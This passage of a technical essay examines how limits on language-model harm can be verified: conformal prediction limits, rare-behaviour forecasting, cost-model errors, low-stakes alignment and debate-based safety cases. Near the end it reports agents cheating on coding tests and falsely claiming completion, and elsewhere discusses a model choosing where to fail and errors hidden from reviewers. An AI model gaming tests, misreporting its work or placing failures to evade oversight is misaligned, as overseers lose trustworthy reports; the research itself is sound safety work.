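Vovk uses the same idea to prove a limit on prediction when each exact input has probability zero. Suppose a method can name several possible outcomes, and the true outcome must be among them at least 95% of the time at almost every such input, whatever the distribution of the data. Vovk proves that the method must then name each possible outcome at least 95% of the time. If the outcomes are "harmful" and "harmless", it must name both at least 90% of the time, even for a policy that has never caused harm. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proves the corresponding result for numerical outcomes.

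A developer might settle for an interval estimate of each query's harm rate that contains the true rate for most queries. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, finds that if no input ever repeats, the widths of such intervals don't shrink to zero as the data grow. If the true harm rate is 0.001 for every query, the minimum average width depends on how often the intervals may miss the true rate.

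| How often an interval may miss the true rate | Minimum average width |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.01% | 0.95 |

The intervals in the first row can be narrow only because the method is allowed to be wrong about one query in twenty. Those errors could include every query about poisonous gas and every query from a person in a crisis. A developer who can't accept errors on 0.01% of queries gets intervals that cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

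Real queries sometimes repeat. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, shows that valid intervals shrink towards zero as data accumulate if there are finitely many possible inputs. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) shows that, with $M$ equally common inputs and $n$ observations, the intervals can become narrow only if $M$ is much smaller than $n^2$. For larger $M$, a sample almost never contains the same input twice, so there is no way to separate an input's true rate from chance. For smaller $M$, the minimum width is proportional to $M^{1/4}/n^{1/2}$, so halving the width takes four times as much data.

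These theorems assume that the tests are random draws, but a developer testing a language model can choose any query and sample as many responses as needed. A doctor can't observe the same patient's treatment 3,000 times under identical conditions. Repeated sampling solves the problem for each query tested, but the argument about the two policies still applies to every other query.

Verifying a per-query limit from samples requires an assumption that connects tested queries to untested ones. Lei and Wasserman show that if outcomes change smoothly with the input, guarantees for small neighbourhoods of inputs become accurate for individual inputs as the amount of data grows. For language models, this means assuming that similar queries lead to similar rates of harm. Jailbreaks are a reason to doubt that assumption, since a small change in wording can turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

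### Guarantees for groups of queries

Guarantees for groups of queries are a compromise between a guarantee on average and a guarantee for each query. A sample can contain many different queries from a group, even if no query occurs twice. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists group guarantees as one way to get around part of the impossibility result.

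The simplest version applies conformal methods separately to each category. Vovk proves that this keeps the error rate within the limit in every category, so a low rate in one can't offset a high rate in another.

The shop could use conformal risk control in the same way, with a separate caution setting for each type of question. For gas questions, where the highest cost is 0.50, a limit of 0.010 would require at least 49 test questions, and with exactly 49, all of them would need a cost of zero. Gas questions make up 1% of traffic, so collecting 49 takes about 4,900 ordinary queries. The shop also needs a classifier to recognise gas questions, and the guarantee then covers the questions the classifier labels as gas. If it mistakes a gas question for one about drain cleaner, that question gets the drain cleaner setting.

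People usually belong to several groups at once. Barber and colleagues find how wide a prediction has to be for each group that contains the patient, then use the widest. An assistant could similarly use the most cautious setting among the groups that contain a query. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) applies risk control to overlapping groups defined by race and sex, to reduce bias in predictions of reoffending.

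The number of groups can't grow without limit. Barber and colleagues measure the complexity of a collection of groups by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. If this dimension is at least about twice the number of observations, no method can do better than one that imposes a much stricter limit on everyone. If it is small compared with the number of observations in the smallest protected group, the predictions are close to the best possible of their kind.

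For example, a developer could represent each query by 1,000 numbers and define a group as all queries within some distance of a given point. This collection of groups has a VC dimension of 1,001. If the smallest protected group makes up 0.1% of traffic, Barber and colleagues' condition requires about 400 million observations, leaving aside an unspecified constant. It requires far fewer if the groups are a few dozen categories chosen in advance.

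Published tests of language models often report results by category, but the samples are small. The HC-RLHF paper compares its model with Safe RLHF in eight categories, including crime, privacy and physical harm, and finds it at least as good in each. The reported percentages are consistent with 83 prompts in total, or about ten per category. Even if all ten responses in a category were harmless, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate would be 26%.

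### Forecasting the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the riskiest queries in a small test to predict how risky the worst query will be once far more people use the model. They don't try to guarantee anything about untested queries.

They first measure each test query's *elicitation probability*, $h(x)$, the chance that a response to it shows some unwanted behaviour. This is the per-query expected cost if the behaviour has a cost of 1 and everything else costs nothing. They then convert it to a score:

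$$\psi(x)=-\log\big(-\log h(x)\big).$$

Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ is roughly linear in $\psi$ when $\psi$ is high. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

Suppose the elicitation probability is at least 0.0001 for the riskiest 1% of queries and at least 0.01 for the riskiest 0.1%. Between these two points, $-\log h$ halves. The method predicts that it will halve again each time queries become ten times rarer. The probability would then be at least 0.1 for the riskiest 0.01% and at least 0.32 for the riskiest 0.001%. A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would probably find nothing, but 100,000 queries would typically include one that produces the behaviour about a third of the time.

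Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, but some forecasts were far enough off that the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250.

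The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A limit set from such forecasts would therefore fail much more often than the 5% of the time a 95% bound allows. Jones and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates in later work.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which is quick to compute from the model. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half.

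The forecasts depend on the test queries coming from the same distribution as later ones. They don't cover people who adapt their queries to the model's responses. The largest deployments in the study were also only about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas ChatGPT gets billions of messages a day. The method can extrapolate only from a tail that appears in the test. If the shop's test contained no gas questions, every query in it would have zero probability of a response that costs 0.50, and the method would have nothing to extrapolate from.

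### What if the cost model is wrong?

All these tests need to know how harmful each response is. People can judge a few thousand responses, but larger tests usually rely on a cost model. If $\hat c$ is the cost model's score and $c$ is the true cost, then

$$\mathbb{E}[c]=\mathbb{E}[\hat c]+\mathbb{E}[c-\hat c].$$

More samples make the estimate of the first term more precise but provide no information about the second. In principle, a developer could use a billion samples to verify that the average score is at most 0.001, even though the true average cost is many times higher.

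Training makes this worse because it favours responses whose harm the cost model underestimates. Suppose the shop's cost model is right on average about drain cleaner but scores half of the wordings at 0.04 and the other half at 0.16, although the true cost is always 0.10. The optimal policy for these scores always answers the wordings scored at 0.04, refuses the other half, and answers 88% of gas questions. Its average score is exactly at the limit of 0.010, but its true average cost is 0.0124, which is 24% over the limit.

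Searching among many responses has the same effect. Suppose every response to some query is harmful and the cost model wrongly passes one in a thousand. If the system samples one response, the chance that a harmful response gets through is 0.1%. If it samples up to 1,000 and stops when one passes, the chance is 63%.

HC-RLHF leaves out the safety labels that fix the zero point of the scores in Safe RLHF, and trains its cost model only on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every response's score wouldn't change any comparison, so the training data don't determine where zero should be. The paper nevertheless treats responses that score above zero as harmful. Its safety test can verify that the average score is below zero, but this doesn't establish how many responses a person would consider harmful.

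A second judge can reveal a problem but may not settle it. GPT-4 judged fewer of RePO's responses safe than the cost model did, but the prompts were largely different, which could explain the disagreement.

The most direct check is for people to label a random sample of the finished policy's responses. If they find no harm in 3,000, the bound of 0.001 applies to harm as people judge it, regardless of the cost model's errors. The sample has to come from the policy after training, because training changes which responses are common and therefore which of the cost model's errors matter. This check still tests only the average harm rate. About 30 of the shop's 3,000 labelled responses would be to gas questions, and finding no harm in those 30 would only bound the harm rate for those customers at about 10%.

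## When is a limit on average harm enough?

A limit on average harm is enough if each harm is small and reparable, the total harm is the sum of the harms from many interactions, and an overseer can correct the policy before much harm builds up. A developer can then check only the average, which is much easier to verify from samples than a limit on every query.

Suppose that in one of every thousand interactions, the shop's assistant recommends a stain remover that doesn't work, and the shop gives the customer a £1 refund. Over a million independent interactions, the refunds come to about £1,000, with a standard deviation of about £32. Even if every bad recommendation goes to someone with a wine stain, the refunds shift the harm from those customers to the shop, and a limit on the average controls the shop's total. Limiting the harm from each query as well would add little protection for those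 customers, and it could make the assistant refuse questions that it usually answers well.

### Christiano's low-stakes condition

*Low stakes alignment*, a 2021 article by Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend (*alignment*), describes a general form of this situation. A situation is low-stakes if nobody cares much about any small number of decisions. People care only about the average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

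Under this condition, a developer can train on the queries that arise and doesn't have to anticipate dangerous ones. A change in the mix of queries can push a fixed policy over its limit on average harm. Here, the model may still do badly for a while when users start asking about something new, but retraining corrects it before much is lost.

Christiano makes this precise by comparing the system with an aligned model that makes every decision as intended. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of the outcome if the system gives response $y$ at step $t$ and is aligned at every later step. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference in $U_t$ between any two responses, and let $k$ be the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from a given one. The goal over $T$ decisions is to keep the total shortfall, compared with the aligned model, within

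$$O\big(\rho\,k\sqrt{T}\big),$$

where $O$ means "up to a constant factor".

The bound comes from replacing the aligned model's decisions with the system's, one at a time. The total shortfall is the sum of the value lost in each of the $T$ replacements. For $k=1$, online learning theory bounds this sum to the order of $\rho\sqrt{T}$, provided that the training objective measures $U_t$ correctly and the loss function is convex. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but Christiano expects, without proving it, that a similar bound holds if training can find the aligned model easily enough.

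Dividing by $T$ gives an average shortfall of about $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$ per decision. Ignoring the constant, if a decision can lose at most 1 and the system learns after each one, the average shortfall falls to 0.001 after a million decisions. If a single decision can lose 1,000, reaching the same average takes a trillion decisions.

The definition of $U_t$ assumes good decisions from the next step on, so it counts only the damage that those decisions can't undo. For example, deleting a file is a small loss if there is a backup, but a large one otherwise.

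Low stakes alone don't make a situation safe. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still do great damage if people couldn't understand what each piece was doing. Retraining helps only if someone notices the harm or the training signal reflects it.

### Safety cases that depend on it

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Developers would train the agent through debates in which AI systems scrutinise each other's claims, which is meant to reward honesty. If training succeeds, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, and continued training keeps the error rate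 within that limit during use. The last step of the argument is that the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

Buhl and colleagues support this last step by restricting the setting. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. Developers then reset the data centre. To sabotage the research, the agent would need to take at least $Z$ bad actions during one run.

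Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and $Z$ is 30. The agent then takes ten bad actions per run on average. If its errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about 1 in 4 million. But from the average alone, Markov's inequality guarantees only that this chance is at most one third. An agent could reach that bound by taking 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others. The argument therefore needs a limit on how errors cluster as well as on how common they are.

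The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute raises this problem in its 2025 research agenda. Standard learning theory treats the failures as randomly distributed, but a sufficiently advanced model might choose where to fail. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error has the worst possible effect, and they use the resets to keep errors in different runs from adding up. They acknowledge that their sketch works only in low-stakes settings, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't operate in such settings.

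A version of Christiano's bound for imperfect training adds a term proportional to $\rho\varepsilon' T$, where $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate that remains after training. Unlike the original term, this one grows linearly with the number of decisions, $T$. With $\rho=1$ and $\varepsilon'=0.001$, $\rho\varepsilon' T$ reaches 1,000 after a million decisions, so continued training limits the average harm but doesn't stop the total from rising.

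A related condition appears in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, where Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a model that only estimates how likely statements are to be true, with a guardrail that withholds answers it predicts will be harmful. They argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous model of this kind, because such a model would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. They explicitly exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, such as a single wrong prediction that leads to a disaster.

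*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) questions whether an overseer can supply the corrections. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier errors. But if AI agents help judge whether the next AI system is safe, an error may be discovered only after a company has deployed a dangerous system. Training on human approval also concentrates the remaining errors among those reviewers are least likely to notice, and agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. An average error rate measured by those reviewers would therefore miss the errors that matter most.

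### The same average with very different totals

Suppose two policies each cause an average harm of 0.001 per interaction, and each is used for a million independent interactions. The small-harm policy causes a harm of 1 with probability 0.001. The rare-disaster policy causes a harm of 1,000 with probability one in a million.

| | Small-harm policy | Rare-disaster policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total harm | 1,000 | 1,000 |
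| Standard deviation of the total | about 32 | 1,000 |
| Chance of no harm at all | practically zero | 37% |
| Chance that the total is at least 2,000 | practically zero | 26% |
| Expected total if the first harm leads to an immediate, complete fix | 1 | 632 |

A limit on average harm can't distinguish these policies. If the shop could afford to compensate people for a total harm of 1,500, it could safely run the small-harm policy, but the rare-disaster policy would bankrupt it about a quarter of the time. CVaR differs between the two only if it averages over less than the worst 0.1% of interactions.

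The last row of the table matters most for Christiano's argument. An overseer discovers the small-harm policy's flaw after about a thousand interactions, at a cost of 1. The rare-disaster policy gives no warning before its first disaster, so correcting it can prevent only later ones. There is a 37% chance that a million interactions pass without harm, leaving the overseer no reason to change anything.

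Over a billion interactions, the rare-disaster policy's total harm would also be predictable, at about a million with a standard deviation of about 3%. An insurer could plan for that total, but planning would not undo the thousand or so disasters behind it.

Small harms can also produce an unpredictable total if they aren't independent. Suppose failures in any two interactions have a correlation of just 0.001, perhaps because one flaw affects many users. The standard deviation of the small-harm policy's total then rises from 32 to about 1,000, the same as the rare-disaster policy's. Copies of one language model share every flaw in its weights, so independence is a strong assumption even when no single response can do much damage.

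*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that an excellent average can hide a few extreme errors, and that researchers should presume any non-zero rate of catastrophic failure is unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise. This is reasonable as a demand for more scrutiny, but it would be very hard to meet as a condition for using a system, because no number of tests without a failure can establish that the rate is exactly zero.

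The theory of learning from mistakes has the same difficulty with disasters. According to *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), nearly all work on sequential decisions assumes that a system can recover from any error, so an algorithm can try every behaviour and make up for its losses later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show where this fails. Once an agent is in Hell, all its actions are equally bad, so a standard that compares the agent only with the best it could do from then on would count it as successful.

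*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) distinguishes between driving the average chance of catastrophe to zero and driving the total chance to zero. Suppose the chance is one half at the first step, one third at the second, one quarter at the third, and so on. The average chance over the first 999 steps is 0.65%, and it keeps falling towards zero, but the chance of getting through all 999 without a catastrophe is one in a thousand.

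### Who bears the harm?

People also disagree about averages when the total is perfectly predictable. Some hold that the total is what matters, and that a cap on each query wastes benefit. Suppose that answering 1,000 questions about poisonous gas prevents 20 injuries and causes five. If a cap allows the assistant to answer only 200 of them, the answers prevent four injuries and cause one. The cap avoids four injuries that the other answers would have caused, but allows 16 that they would have prevented, so 12 more people get hurt than without it.

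Others object that the five people injured may never have queried the policy or benefited from it. Someone else may have used an answer to harm them. Preventing an injury to a stranger doesn't repair theirs. On this view, each person is owed a limit on the risk that others impose on them, regardless of the total harm.

Safety regulators have long dealt with the same conflict. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes an equity-based criterion, which gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, and a utility-based criterion, which weighs the benefits of a safety measure against its cost. Critics say that the equity-based criterion often leads to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases and to benefits at disproportionate cost, and that the utility-based criterion sets no upper bound on risk and ignores ethical considerations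 beyond the balance of costs and benefits.

HSE uses both. Above a certain level of risk, it considers an activity unacceptable whatever its benefits, barring exceptional circumstances. Below that level, it mainly weighs benefits against costs. Its guideline for the highest tolerable risk of death is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for society's benefit. Under a separate guideline for major industrial sites, the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people should be no more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

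Gas supplies in British homes show why the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) doesn't rely on an average. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year on average across the population, below the one in a million that HSE treats as broadly acceptable. But some landlords avoided paying for simple safety checks, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE took enforcement action despite the low average.

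Rules for rocket launches separate these concerns even more clearly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies several limits to each launch, as set out in the FAA's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*:

- **Total risk:** the expected number of casualties among the public must be at most 0.0001.
- **Individual risk:** no member of the public may have a chance of more than one in a million of becoming a casualty.
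- **Severe accidents:** the operator must protect against accidents with severe consequences. One way is to show that any reasonably foreseeable type of failure would cause at most 0.001 casualties on average if it happened.

The limit on individual risk forces an operator that uses the whole allowance for total risk to spread it over at least 100 people. But a failure that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening and would injure 50 people adds only 0.00005 to the expected number of casualties. No individual's risk from it exceeds one in a million. Only the rule on severe accidents addresses such a failure, because 50 casualties is far above that rule's threshold of 0.001.

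The individual limits used by both regulators resemble a per-query constraint more than an almost-sure one. They limit each person's chance of harm, but somebody may still die even when every limit is met. HSE's limit covers a year, whereas the FAA's covers one launch, so a person near a busy launch site could face a risk of 1 in 10,000 from 100 launches. A per-query limit likewise doesn't cap a person's total risk from repeated queries. If someone asks 1,000 questions a year, a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 allows an average risk of only 1 in 10 million per question.

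A limit on each person's risk doesn't limit total harm. If, each year, each of 700 million users had a one-in-a-million chance of dying because of an assistant, about 700 would die annually. HSE also notes that a risk can be low for each person but unacceptable in total. A developer who accepts both sides' concerns therefore needs a budget on total harm, a limit for each person and some protection against disasters.

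How much the individual limit matters depends on whether the same people receive the benefits and bear the harm. If every customer asks a similar mix of many questions and can recover from a bad answer, a low average benefits each of them in the long run. Someone who asks only one question, or who is harmed by an answer to somebody else's, gets no long-run benefit to make up for the harm.

### Do agents meet the low-stakes condition?

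An assistant that only recommends stain removers may meet Christiano's condition. An agent that can send payments, change live software or delete records on outside systems usually doesn't meet it, unless the developer limits what its actions can do.

The loss from one action can be large and permanent, which makes $\rho$ large. The number of decisions before a correction, $k$, can also be much larger than it seems, because many copies act at once. If 10,000 copies each take one action per second and the developer retrains daily, $k$ is 864 million. A flaw that causes one unit of harm per million actions would cause about 864 units before the next update.

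The setting proposed by Buhl and colleagues avoids much of this by keeping the agent offline. An agent that works on a customer's systems is outside that setting, and resetting its own computer doesn't undo the changes it made elsewhere. The harm may also fall on people who never agreed to use the agent, and who can't report a problem to a developer they don't know about.

Errors are also not always rare or evenly spread. Bowkis and colleagues cite 2026 results from Anthropic and OpenAI on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Ordinary work contains few such tasks, so these rates are weak evidence about the average error rate, but they illustrate how an agent could have a low error rate overall and a high one in a particular kind of situation.

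Developers can bring some tasks closer to meeting the condition. Backups and spending limits reduce $\rho$, and a monitor that can pause every copy of the model at once reduces the harm that builds up before a correction. If an agent edits a copy of some software and a person reviews the changes before release, the task may be low-stakes even if it wouldn't be when the same model has direct access to the live system.

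Irreversible actions need a check beforehand. UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single response decides the result, and Buhl and colleagues suggest generating and checking several candidate actions before taking one. Three independent checks that each miss a harmful action 10% of the time will all miss it 0.1% of the time. But if the checks are copies of one model that miss the same harmful actions, all three may miss it 10% of the time, and the extra checks then add no protection.
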